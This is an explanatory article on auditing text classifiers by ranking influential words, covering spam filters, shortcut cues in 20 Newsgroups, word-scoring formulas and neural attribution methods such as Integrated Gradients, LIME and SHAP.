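# Auditing text classifiers by ranking their most influential words

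## What a word-ranking audit is and what it asks

A text classifier is a program that assigns a message to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate mail, or one of several discussion groups. Most compute a numerical score for the message and use it to choose the class. Builders and buyers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on labelled messages that the builder held out of training. Accuracy is the share of those messages that the classifier puts in the right class.

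A word-ranking audit is a quick way to examine how a text classifier reaches its answers, which its accuracy doesn't show. The auditor lists the words that move the score most toward each class and asks whether those words have anything to do with what the classes mean.

### Scoring a message by hand

The simplest classifiers treat a message as a bag of words, a record of which words occur and how often, without their order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same bag. The classifier stores a word weight for every word in its vocabulary, positive if the word counts toward one class and negative if it counts toward the other. A message's score is a fixed starting value plus the weights of its words, each multiplied by the number of times the word occurs.

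In many of these models the score is a log-odds: the natural logarithm of the probability of one class divided by the probability of the other. Zero means even odds, and every additional 0.69 doubles the odds. Suppose that positive means spam, that the starting value is −0.4, and that the message reads "free lunch tomorrow". With invented weights of +1.6 for "free", −0.9 for "lunch" and −1.1 for "tomorrow", the sum is

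−0.4 + 1.6 − 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.8.

Raising *e* to the power −0.8 gives odds of about 0.45 to 1, which is a spam probability of 0.45/1.45, or 31%. The message goes to the inbox. Replacing "tomorrow" with "prize" (+2.0) raises the score to 2.3 and the probability to 91%.

Because the score is a sum, anyone can read off how much each word moved it. The amount a word moves the score of a particular message is called its attribution. A neural classifier's score is not a simple sum of this kind, so the auditor has to estimate attributions.

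Lists of influential words became familiar through the spam filters of the early 2000s. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) described a filter he built from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. The filter used each word's counts in the two sets to estimate the probability that a message containing the word is spam. To score a new message, it combined the fifteen word probabilities furthest from 0.5. His combining rule is the addition above in another notation. He gave "sex" a probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99, which are log-odds of about 3.5 and 4.6. Their sum, 8.1, corresponds to the 99.97% probability he reported for a message containing both.

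Graham printed the fifteen words for several messages, and some of them surprised him. The code "ff0000", which makes text bright red in a web page, was as strong a sign of spam as any pornographic term. None of his spams contained "describe", so the word counted as strong evidence that a message was not spam.

### The 20 Newsgroups case

The standard cautionary case comes from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of 1993 posts to Usenet, a network of public discussion groups. *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing* (2014) counts 19,997 posts, about 1,000 from each of twenty groups. Each post's correct label is the group its author sent it to.

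Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a support vector machine to separate the atheism posts from the Christianity posts. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. Its score was not a sum of word weights, so they examined it with LIME, a method introduced in the same paper. LIME deletes words at random from one message, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a short list of weights to those changes.

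For one post the list contained "Posting", "Host" and "Re", none of which is related to either belief. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were in the atheism class. The word comes from a header line, NNTP-Posting-Host. According to *ENH Add filters on newsgroup text*, a note on a change to the software library scikit-learn, that line appears at different rates in different groups. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then picked out the names of frequent posters.

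Ribeiro and colleagues then measured how much this hurt the classifier's performance. They collected 819 web pages on atheism and 819 on Christianity, and compared the original classifier with one trained on data from which they had removed many of the suspect words by hand.

| Classifier | Held-out newsgroup posts | Outside web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned data | 88.6% | 69.0% |

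Random guessing would score 50% on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned very little that held outside the newsgroups. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse of the two classifiers. But the cleaned classifier's accuracy also fell by almost 20 points on the web pages. Either the cleaning missed many bad cues, or web pages about religion are worded differently from newsgroup arguments about it.

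The same paper contains good evidence that reading word lists is worthwhile. Ribeiro and colleagues hired online workers with no training in machine learning, showed them ten posts with ten influential words each, and asked which words to delete. After three rounds, which took each worker a total of under eleven minutes, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers did not know existed. The workers also largely agreed with each other. With the better of two ways of choosing posts, workers deleted about 200 words on average, and 174 words were each deleted by at least half of the workers.

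Fuller word lists come from a different model on the same collection. ELI5's *Debugging scikit-learn text classification pipeline*, a tutorial for a Python library that displays classifier weights, trains a logistic regression (a bag-of-words model whose weights add up in the way shown above) on four groups: atheism, Christianity, computer graphics and medicine. Its accuracy on 1,502 test posts was 0.891. Each class has its own set of weights, and these were the strongest for the two religious groups:

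| Toward atheism | Toward Christianity | Against Christianity |
|---|---|---|
| mathew 1.991 | rutgers 1.193 | host −1.243 |
| keith 1.925 | church 1.030 | nntp −1.181 |
| atheism 1.834 | christians 1.021 | posting −0.894 |
| okcforum 1.813 | clh 0.946 | graphics −0.852 |
| go 1.697 | christ 0.899 | |
| psuvm 1.696 | christian 0.797 | |
| believing 1.617 | | |
| psu 1.594 | | |

Only two of the eight atheism words, "atheism" and "believing", concern the topic. Most of the rest are names and fragments of e-mail addresses. The words listed for computer graphics, such as "graphics", "images", "files" and "software", all concern the topic. An auditor who read only that list would have passed the classifier. The lists also contain only a tiny fraction of the 35,788 words that the model weights.

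When the tutorial strips headers and signatures from the posts, accuracy falls to 0.852. ELI5 treats this lower figure as the fairer one, which is probably right, but the tutorial has no outside messages to check it on, and the drop alone doesn't prove it. The cleaning was also incomplete. "Rutgers" was still among the strongest Christianity words in a later model, and in one of the posts it came from athos.rutgers.edu, an address in the line that introduces a quotation from an earlier post.

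Researchers who study such faults now use 20 Newsgroups as practice material. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) surveyed 15 papers on repairing classifiers with the help of explanations and found that five used the collection because it has so many accidental cues. *GrASP* (2021), which presents a tool for extracting patterns from text, still found "keith" in it, along with the surname "mozumder" and the ">" sign.

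### Three steps from a list to a fault

An auditor who sees "keith" near the top of a list and declares the classifier faulty has made three inferences. The first is that the word corresponds to an identifiable cue in the messages, meaning a word, phrase or surface mark that helps the classifier decide. The second is that the classifier relies on that cue, and the third is that relying on it is wrong for the job. Each of these can fail while the others hold.

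To find the cue behind a listed word, an auditor has to read the messages that contain it. In *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, a current example in scikit-learn's documentation, the five strongest atheism words include "keith" and "caltech". A search for "caltech" brings up a post that quotes Keith Allan Schneider, whose address is at caltech.edu. At least in that post, the two words are part of the same cue, one man's address in a quotation line.

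Readers can also misinterpret the words if they look only at the list. "Programming" often occurred in Graham's spam, in messages from people selling satellite dishes, according to *Plan for Spam FAQ*. His legitimate mail was full of the subject, so a reader could easily take the word as a sign of legitimate mail. After scikit-learn strips headers, signatures and quotations, the top atheism word is "don", which could be another prolific poster but is more likely the first part of "don't", since the library's default word splitter breaks at apostrophes. Very unequal class sizes, or many near-copies of one message, can also push odd words up a list.

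Data can contain a cue that the classifier doesn't use. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019) studies a test in which a program must choose which of two statements makes an argument work. The rule of choosing the statement that contains "not" applies in 64% of cases and gives the right answer in 61% of those. This would be true even if no one had ever trained a model on the test. The paper examines separately whether its models exploit such cues.

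The most direct way to check whether a classifier relies on a word is to remove it and see whether the prediction changes. An April 2016 blog post on the method, *LIME*, does this for another newsgroup classifier, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) with 92.4% accuracy. Deleting "Host" and "NNTP" from one newsgroup post lowered the predicted probability of the atheism class from 0.57 to about 0.31, so the classifier did use those words on that post.

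A word ranking can show that a classifier relies on a cue, but not that it needs the cue to classify accurately. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a widely used collection of real and fake news articles. The strongest words for real news were newswire habits such as "said" and the names of weekdays. The strongest for fake news were web-publishing terms such as "video" and "getty", the latter from picture credits. An auditor could easily mistake this list for evidence that the classifier needs these few words.

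When Verma removed the 1,000 strongest words from the vocabulary, the F1 score fell only from 0.981 to 0.926. F1 combines missed fakes and false alarms into one score, with a maximum of 1. The list showed only a small part of a difference in house style that ran through the whole text.

Whether relying on a word is a fault depends on where the classifier will be used. Auditors usually suspect a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not what the label means. Header words were a shortcut in the newsgroups because no web page about atheism carries an NNTP-Posting-Host line, and the damage is visible in the 57.3% figure. Graham included headers in his filter on purpose. They identified the servers and mail programs his spam came through, and he expected spammers to find them harder to disguise than the text. The filter only had to sort his own future mail, which would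 also have headers. An auditor could not tell from either ranked list that header words were a defect in the newsgroup classifier but a sensible feature in Graham's filter.

### What "informal" means

A word-ranking audit is an informal method. An interpretability method is formal if someone has proved a stated property of its output, for example that its attributions obey a certain axiom, or that a set of words it names is enough to determine the classifier's answer. An informal method has no such proof, though it can still be careful.

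For a bag-of-words model, the list is exact because it shows the same weights the classifier uses. But no theorem shows that a classifier will fail on other messages if the ten words on its list look wrong.

Informal work can still include good measurements. To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers on reviews of books and DVDs. Each classifier used at most ten words in any review, so they knew which words LIME should find, and it recovered more than 90% of them. This is strong evidence about those classifiers on those reviews, but it doesn't guarantee the same result for another classifier.

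The paper's one proved guarantee is that the messages its procedure chooses to show a human reader will cover at least 63% of the word importance that the best possible set of the same size would cover. An auditor will therefore see a fair share of the words that LIME rates as important, but still has to judge whether "Posting" should be one of them.

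## Making the ranked lists for simple classifiers

For a bag-of-words classifier, an auditor can rank words by the trained classifier's weights or by their counts in the labelled messages. The counts show what a classifier could have learned, but not whether it did.

Most lists of this kind use one of four scores. A logistic regression weight always describes a trained model. The naive Bayes log ratio does so only if the classifier is a naive Bayes model. The z-statistic and the log-odds score with an informative prior describe only the data.

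An invented corpus shows how they differ. It has 1,000 scam messages and 1,000 ordinary ones, and the table gives the number of messages that contain each word.

| Word | Scam messages | Ordinary messages |
|---|---|---|
| prize | 200 | 10 |
| free | 300 | 100 |
| voucher | 8 | 0 |
| meeting | 5 | 150 |

### The naive Bayes log ratio

A naive Bayes classifier estimates how probable each word is in each class, and treats the words of a message as independent of each other once the class is known. If *s* scam messages and *o* ordinary messages contain a word, and the classes hold Nₛ and Nₒ messages, the word's score is

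log ratio = ln[(s + 1)/(Nₛ + 2)] − ln[(o + 1)/(Nₒ + 2)].

With 1,000 messages in each class, the denominators cancel. "Prize" gets ln(201/11) = +2.91, so its presence multiplies the odds of a scam by about 18. "Voucher" gets +2.20, "free" +1.09 and "meeting" −3.23.

Adding 1 to each count is called add-one smoothing. Without it, "voucher" would have an infinite weight, and one occurrence would determine the classification regardless of the rest of the message. The amount added also affects the ranking. Adding 0.1 instead of 1 would raise "voucher" to 4.39, above "prize" at 2.99.

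The standard naive Bayes model counts every occurrence of a word, not every message. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, give its smoothed estimate as

P(word | class) = (occurrences in the class + 1) / (all words in the class + vocabulary size),

and the log ratio again compares the two classes. They add that counting a word only once per message often works better for sentiment and several other tasks.

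In the Bernoulli version, absent words also affect the decision, as Stanford NLP's *The Bernoulli model* explains. In the invented corpus, the absence of "free" would lower a message's log-odds by 0.25, so adding the word would raise them by 1.34, not 1.09. An auditor who copies log ratios from a Bernoulli classifier without this correction will understate the influence of common words most.

### Logistic regression weights

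Logistic regression, the model behind ELI5's newsgroup lists, computes

P(scam) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)),

where *b* is the starting value, each *x* is the count of one word in the message and each *w* is that word's weight. Training looks for the weights that minimise

the sum over messages of −ln P(correct label), plus a penalty on large weights.

An L2 penalty is (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights, and an L1 penalty is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The builder chooses λ, usually by trying several values on held-out messages.

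Logistic regression learns all its weights together, so words that tend to occur together share the weight, and an informative word can have a low one. Naive Bayes counts each of these words in full. O'Connor (2020), in *Logistic Regression Classifiers*, describes logistic regression as avoiding this "double counting".

An L2 penalty limits the weights of rare words. For each message that contains a given word once, the error is the correct label (1 for scam, 0 for ordinary) minus the predicted probability of a scam. When training has finished, the word's weight equals the sum of these errors divided by λ. No error can exceed 1, so with λ = 10 the weight of "voucher", which occurs in eight messages, cannot exceed 0.8. The limit for "free" is 30, which is too high to matter.

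An L1 penalty leaves a weight at exactly zero unless the magnitude of E reaches λ. With λ = 10, "voucher" could never appear on the list, even if it predicted scams perfectly. L1 lists are therefore short and easy to read, but a word may be missing because it is rare or because a word that often appears with it is listed instead.

Many classifiers also rescale the counts before training, usually with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its basic form, TF-IDF multiplies each count by ln(N/n), where N is the number of messages and n is the number that contain the word. Here the factor is 1.61 for "free" and 5.52 for "voucher". Software often also scales each message so that long and short messages have comparable values.

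Without a penalty, multiplying the counts would make the weight of "voucher" 5.52 times smaller and leave its effect on the score unchanged. An L2 penalty grows with the square of the weight, so the penalty for a given effect from "voucher" is about 30 times smaller than with raw counts, while the penalty for the same effect from "free" is only 2.6 times smaller. TF-IDF therefore lets rare words influence the score more, even though their printed weights look small. An auditor should multiply each weight by the word's typical rescaled value before ranking.

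Rescaling can also improve accuracy. On the cleaned newsgroup posts, TF-IDF raised the accuracy of ELI5's classifier from 0.852 to 0.892. The tutorial tuned the penalty strength separately for each version, because a fixed one might have suited one scale better than the other. Comparing lists from two versions of a classifier requires the same precaution.

### The log-odds score with an informative prior

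Political scientists face a similar ranking problem when they ask which words separate two parties. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared what Democratic and Republican senators said about abortion in 1999 and 2000. It decided against classifier weights because a senator's party influences her words, rather than the reverse. That objection doesn't apply to an auditor who wants to know what a classifier does, but it is a good reason to describe the data with a separate score.

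Two obvious ways of scoring words gave poor lists. Ranking by the difference between a word's shares of each party's speech put "to" and "the" at the top, because chance differences are largest for common words. Ranking by the ratio of the parties' odds of using a word pushed rare words up the list. "April" ranked above "baby" and its variants, because Republicans had 7.4 times the Democrats' odds of using "April" and 5.4 times their odds of using the "baby" words.

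The remedy has two parts. It adds some imaginary text to each class, with words in their normal proportions, and then divides the log-odds difference by its estimated standard error:

δ = ln[(s + a)/(Tₛ + A − s − a)] − ln[(o + a)/(Tₒ + A − o − a)]

score = δ / √[1/(s + a) + 1/(o + a)].

Here *s* and *o* are the number of times the word occurs in each class, and Tₛ and Tₒ are the total numbers of words in those classes. A is the number of imaginary words added to each class, and *a* is how many of them are this word. These imaginary words are the informative prior, which shrinks every word's estimated difference between the classes toward zero and has the most effect on words with few real occurrences.

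For the invented corpus, suppose that each class has 20,000 words, counting each word once per message, that A is 2,000, and that the normal proportions come from the two classes combined. Then *a* is 20 for "free" and 0.4 for "voucher". The scores are 10.1 for "prize", 9.2 for "free", 1.9 for "voucher" and −8.7 for "meeting". "Voucher" has the largest δ of the four, 3.04, but its standard error is 1.62.

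Taking the proportions from the audited messages uses the same data twice. Monroe and colleagues did this too, but nearly all their background text came from Senate speeches on other subjects. An auditor of a scam filter would do better to take the proportions from a large sample of other mail.

In the Senate speeches, dividing by the standard error removed most of the oddities, but "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" were still among the top twenty Republican words. Adding the prior replaced them with the stems of "alive", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessary". Users of ready-made code should check which prior it uses, because the first example for *fightin_words*, a Python package for this score, gives every word the same small prior of 0.05, which contains no information about normal usage.

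Monroe and colleagues also tried a variant, equivalent to an L1 penalty, that sets most differences to exactly zero. They ran it on speeches congratulating home-state sports teams, where they expected no party difference, and it returned only a handful of words, with very small scores. An auditor can run a similar check by splitting one class at random and ranking the words that distinguish the two halves, since any words with large scores are noise.

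### The z-statistic and its premise

The fourth score asks how surprising a word's split between the classes would be if the word carried no information. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use the standard formula

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n],

where *n* is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences in the class of interest, and p₀ is the share expected by chance. For the invented corpus, *n* counts messages and p₀ is 0.5, which is right only because the classes are equal in size. "Free" occurs in 400 messages, 75% of them scams, so its z is 0.25/0.025 = 10.0.

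| Word | Naive Bayes log ratio | Informative-prior score | z-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | +2.91 | +10.1 | +13.1 |
| voucher | +2.20 | +1.9 | +2.8 |
| free | +1.09 | +9.2 | +10.0 |
| meeting | −3.23 | −8.7 | −11.6 |

"Voucher" ranks above "free" on the log ratio and below it on both of the other scores. All of these orders are valid because the log ratio measures how far one occurrence moves a naive Bayes score, while the other two measure how strong the evidence is that the association is real. In this corpus, "free" moves 400 messages by 1.09 each, and "voucher" moves eight by 2.20. An auditor looking for common cues should start with "free", but "voucher" could still decide how the classifier labels an individual customer's message.

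With two equal classes, a word that appears in n messages, all from the same class, has a z of √n, so "voucher" would need to appear in many more messages to count as well established. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at once and divided their 1% significance level by that number, which puts the threshold at a z of about 5. A word found in only one class would need to appear in about 25 messages to reach it.

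The evidence also grows with the size of the corpus. If every count were ten times larger, the z for "free" would rise from 10.0 to 31.6, while its log ratio would stay at about 1.1. In a large enough corpus, even trivial differences pass any fixed z threshold, so a word that passes isn't necessarily important.

Gardner and colleagues add a strong premise to the formula. They argue that understanding language is a competency problem, which they define as a task in which no single feature, such as one word, should give any information about the label. A person who knows English can understand "amazing" in a sarcastic or negated sentence and wouldn't judge a film review by that word alone. On this view, every word with a high z is an artifact, a flaw in the data.

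Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove such a flaw. Suppose a biased collection process discards half of the negative reviews that contain "amazing". The word's positive share then settles at two thirds, however many reviews the collectors gather.

The premise suits a test of language understanding much better than a scam filter. Gardner and colleagues accept that using "amazing" is helpful if the aim is only to classify reviews accurately. They also find exceptions in their own data, such as the pairing of "have" with "of" in a task about whether a phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it. They don't count this pairing as an artifact, because grammar almost always settles the answer. "Prize" is likewise sensible evidence of a scam. An auditor can use the formula without the premise by treating a high z as a reason to read the messages, not as proof of a fault.

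High-z words affect some trained models. Gardner and colleagues used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, and fed them one at a time to ALBERT, a neural language model trained on the collection. The high-z words raised the model's average probability for their label by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points more than the low-z words did. On a much smaller collection, with a different model, the difference was 2.2 points. These figures are weak evidence about how the models treat the same words in context, because one-word inputs are very different from real sentence pairs.

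### Choices that change the list

Words can't be ranked until someone decides what counts as a word. If the list is meant to describe the classifier, the auditor should use the definition in the classifier's own code. Other definitions are still useful for exploring the data, as long as the auditor doesn't present the result as the classifier's list.

Deleting stop words is usually a mistake in an audit, though many analysts begin that way. Stop words are very common words, such as "the", "of" and "to", that seem to carry little meaning. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) kept only the stop words in each text from six collections, shuffled them, and trained BERT, a neural language model, on the result. Guessing would be right half the time on these tasks.

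| Collection | BERT on full text | BERT on shuffled stop words |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp business reviews | 97.6% | 77.3% |
| IMDB film reviews | 94.2% | 68.7% |
| BoolQ yes/no questions | 66.9% | 63.1% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 85.2% | 60.5% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank film reviews | 92.4% | 60.3% |
| Tweets, by emotion | 98.4% | 57.8% |

Some of this signal may be real meaning. The stop list, taken from the NLTK software library, includes "no" and "not", which help show whether a review is favourable. But on BoolQ, the stop words alone came within four points of the full text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such words are uninformative.

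Models trained on full text also learn these patterns. When Liusie and colleagues trained BERT on complete IMDB reviews and then tested it on only the shuffled stop words from other IMDB reviews, it was right 57.7% of the time. A network of the same design without pretraining reached 60.0%. The non-pretrained network's predictions on tweets still followed the stop-word patterns of the film reviews, while BERT's did so only mildly. The non-pretrained network's accuracy on full text also fell from 88.2% on reviews to 59.1% on tweets, but tweets differ from film reviews in too many ways to attribute the whole drop to stop words.

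If an auditor hides function words, the list no longer shows this kind of reliance, but the classifier still has it. In SNLI, the two words with the highest z for the "neither" label were "for" and "to". Stop lists can also delete words that matter to the topic. Monroe and colleagues point out that a standard list would remove "her" from a debate about abortion. They argue that function words crowd the top of a badly made list because they are frequent, and that a score that allows for chance variation addresses this cause.

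Deleting stop words from the classifier itself is a separate decision, and the benefit is doubtful. According to Jurafsky and Martin, it doesn't improve accuracy in most applications. In ELI5's tutorial, it raised the cleaned newsgroup classifier's score from 0.852 to 0.871, but the gain was only 0.001 once the tutorial used TF-IDF.

Rare words are usually kept off the list by setting a minimum frequency. This shortens the list but doesn't fix the score, so the words that barely meet the minimum move to the top. Monroe and colleagues give the example of a published ranking of baby names by the mother's education, which included only names used at least ten times. The top names included Lucienne, Glynnis, Dov and Akiva, which probably had barely more than ten uses. In the invented corpus, a minimum of ten messages would remove "voucher", but a word found in exactly ten scam messages and no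 ordinary ones would get a log ratio of +2.40 and take its place. The minimum should at least count messages rather than uses, so that a word repeated ten times in one message doesn't qualify. Even then, a word can qualify because the same message was copied many times.

Counting messages rather than occurrences is safer for the z-statistic too. Gardner and colleagues counted every occurrence, but the formula assumes that occurrences are independent, which six uses of "free" in the same scam message are not.

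Punctuation and headers, like function words, belong in the list if the classifier receives them. Gardner and colleagues removed punctuation before computing their scores, which is harmless for their purpose but would hide a scam filter's reliance on exclamation marks or currency signs. The newsgroup header words were discovered only because somebody had left them in.

A list of single words can also hide what a classifier has learned from phrases. "Free" means different things in "free prize" and "feel free to call". Wang and Manning (2012), in *Baselines and bigrams*, found that adding two-word phrases consistently improved sentiment classifiers, so many classifiers use them. Phrases make a list easier to interpret, but they divide a word's evidence among many rarer entries and make the vocabulary much larger, which raises the threshold for z. If the software applies a stop list before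 forming pairs, it can also create phrases that aren't in the original text. For example, deleting "of" turns "free of charge" into "free charge".

The length of the list matters most when the auditor compares classes. ELI5's tables showed the ten largest entries for each class, including the starting value, whether they counted for or against the class. Computer graphics therefore got nine words in its favour and none against, while Christianity got six in favour and four against. Printing the same number of words in each direction is fairer. The auditor should fix that number before looking at the words, because anyone who keeps extending the list will eventually find something odd. Each entry should also show how many messages of each class contain the word, so that a reader can tell words like "voucher" from words like "free".

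## Making the ranked lists for neural classifiers

A neural classifier turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and passes the embeddings through layers that combine them. A word's effect on the score therefore depends on the rest of the message, so the classifier has no fixed word weights to rank. The auditor has to compute attributions for each message and then average them across messages to make the ranked list.

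### Computing attributions for one message

The simplest method is to delete one word and score the message again:

attribution of word *i* = s(message) − s(message without word *i*).

A message of 50 words needs 51 runs of the classifier. The score *s* should be in log-odds, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. Raising the log-odds from 3 to 6 only raises the probability from 95.3% to 99.8%, so a word that adds 3 to the log-odds can seem to have almost no influence in a message the classifier is sure about.

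Measuring a word's influence by deleting it fails when another word in the text has the same effect. Suppose a message contains "prize" and "winner", and its log-odds of spam are +3 if at least one of them is present and −2 if neither is. Deleting either word alone leaves the log-odds at +3, so both get an attribution of zero, although deleting both would lower the log-odds by 5. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), an audit of language models that return class probabilities directly, gives the example of a medical note with two warning signs, either of which is enough to make the case urgent.

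Gradient times input is much faster, because one pass forward and one pass backward through the network give an attribution for every token. The gradient measures how fast the score changes when each number in an embedding changes slightly. For a token with embedding numbers x₁, x₂ and so on,

attribution = x₁ · ∂s/∂x₁ + x₂ · ∂s/∂x₂ + …

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a word's exact contribution in a bag-of-words model, because the gradient is the word's weight and the input is its count. In a neural network, the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. Suppose the score rises by 4 as one number in a word's embedding goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. If that number is 2, the gradient is zero, so the attribution is also zero, even though the word raised the score by 4.

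Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by starting from a baseline, an input that should carry no information. It moves from the baseline to the real message in a straight line, in many small steps, and averages the gradient along the way:

attribution = (x₁ − b₁) · (average ∂s/∂x₁) + (x₂ − b₂) · (average ∂s/∂x₂) + …

where the *b*'s are the baseline's numbers. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 4 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 2 and the distance is 2, which gives the correct attribution of 4.

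The attributions for a whole message should add up to the difference between its score and the baseline's score. If they don't, the auditor should use more steps. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) gives 20 to 1,000 steps as the reference range for transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's language models.

Choosing the baseline is harder because no text is empty to a network. Common choices are all-zero embeddings, or a message of the same length that repeats a padding, mask or unknown-word token. If the network gives a row of mask tokens log-odds of +1 for spam, the attributions account only for the difference between the real message's log-odds and +1.

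The calculation also works on a general language model that answers with the name of a class. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) had two Phi-3 models label prompts as "Evaluation" or "Deployment", and used the difference between the two answers' scores as *s*. It set the attributions of the surrounding instructions to zero so that only words from the prompt being labeled could appear in the results. An auditor of a prompted classifier should do the same, because words from the instructions may otherwise fill the list.

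LIME, the random-deletion method from the newsgroup case, needs no access to the network's internals. It describes each shortened copy of the message by a row of ones and zeros, z₁, z₂ and so on, for the words it kept or lost, and chooses the weights φ that minimise

the sum over copies of π · (s − φ₀ − φ₁z₁ − φ₂z₂ − …)², plus a penalty on large weights.

*s* is the classifier's score for the copy, π is larger for copies closer to the original, and each φ is one word's attribution. For "prize" and "winner", fitting all four possible copies with equal π and no penalty gives each word 2.5. If π is 1 for the full message, 0.5 for a copy missing one word and 0.1 for a copy missing both, each word gets only 1.0. Giving more weight to copies close to the original therefore brings back some of the weakness of single-word deletion.

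Random deletion also produces broken text unlike the text the classifier was trained on. *LIME-LLM* (2026) instead fills the gaps with fluent wording from a language model. It reports better results than LIME on all three of its test collections, and results comparable to Integrated Gradients. But fluent replacements often change a whole phrase, which makes it harder to attribute the effect to a single word.

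SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Imagine adding the words of a message in random order and noting how much the score changes when each one arrives. A word's attribution is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = sum over sets S of the other words of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [s(S with *i*) − s(S)],

where M is the number of words in the message and |S| is the number in the set. In the example, whichever of "prize" and "winner" arrives first gets 5 and the other gets 0, so each averages 2.5.

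A message of 20 words has more than a million subsets, so software samples them. KernelSHAP, the common version, fits the same kind of equation as LIME but sets π so that the weights approximate Shapley values. With 512 subsets per message, Delaunay needed 1.3 to 3.2 seconds for each.

SHAP also needs a rule for absent words. For running text, the usual rule is to delete or mask them. For tables of numbers, such as word counts, the software can substitute values from a set of background examples. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods on tabular data, used 200 training examples as the background set.

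The choice of background affects SHAP values even for a bag-of-words model, where a word's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its count in the message and its average count in the background. "Free" had a naive Bayes weight of 1.09 and occurred in 20% of the messages in the invented scam corpus. With the whole corpus as background, its SHAP value is 1.09 × 0.8 = 0.87 in a message that contains it once and −0.22 in a message without it. With only ordinary messages as background, 10% of which contain "free", the values are 0.98 and −0.11. Two auditors using different backgrounds can therefore correctly report different attributions for the same classifier and message.

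### Which methods find a planted shortcut

These methods often disagree about real messages. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022) shows a film review in which one method scored the word "eastwood" highest, another scored it lowest, and two more put it in the middle. We can't tell which method is right without knowing what the classifier relies on.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by planting shortcuts in the training data, in a larger study that their blog post of the same name describes. They used sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, IMDB film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They copied some examples, inserted invented words into the copies, and set each copy's label by a rule. The copies made each collection 20% larger.

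Under the single-word rule, one invented word determined the label. Under the word-in-context rule, an invented word determined the label only if another invented word was also present. Under the ordered-pair rule, the order of two invented words determined the label. For example, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" was labeled negative because "zeroa" came first. For the two-word rules, single invented words were also inserted into other examples without changing the labels, so that neither word was informative alone.

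They trained two kinds of classifier on each collection, BERT and an LSTM (an older type of network that processes a text token by token). These models were right on at least 99.7% of new messages that contained a shortcut, while models trained on the original data were right on 50%. The models therefore relied on the invented words in these messages. Average accuracy on ordinary messages fell by no more than 0.6 points.

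The study also included a simple method, the gradient norm, which is the square root of the sum of a token's squared gradients and ignores the embedding. The table shows precision on the Treebank sentences. Precision is the share of the top one or two tokens (as many as the rule used) that were planted words.

| Method | BERT: single word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
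|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask (BERT) or unknown-word (LSTM) baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

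The gradient norm was almost perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it found only about half of the words in two-word shortcuts. Gradient times input did well on the LSTM and badly on BERT. Longer texts made the task harder for most methods. On IMDB reviews with the word-in-context rule, a reader looking for both planted words would have to read to about the 97th token, on average, in LIME's ranking for BERT, but only to the second token in the gradient norm's ranking.

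The settings mattered as much as the method. Averaging a token's gradients instead of taking their norm lowered precision for BERT on the single-word Treebank task from 0.99 to about 0.4, probably because positive and negative gradients cancel. On single-word IMDB shortcuts with BERT, Integrated Gradients had a precision of 0.99 with a mask baseline, 0.59 with a zero baseline and 0.28 with a padding baseline. Increasing its steps from 100 to 1,000 rarely made a difference. LIME's precision on ordered pairs in IMDB rose from 0.44 with 100 copies to 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.71 with 3,000.

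Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm for checking whether BERT has learned a simple word combination. The norm is never negative, so it doesn't show which class a word favours and can't produce a ranked list for each class by itself. An auditor could use it to find candidate words, then delete each one to see which way the score moves. The evidence is limited because each figure comes from a single training run, and an invented word that determines the label is probably easier to find than a word like "keith", which only shifts the odds.

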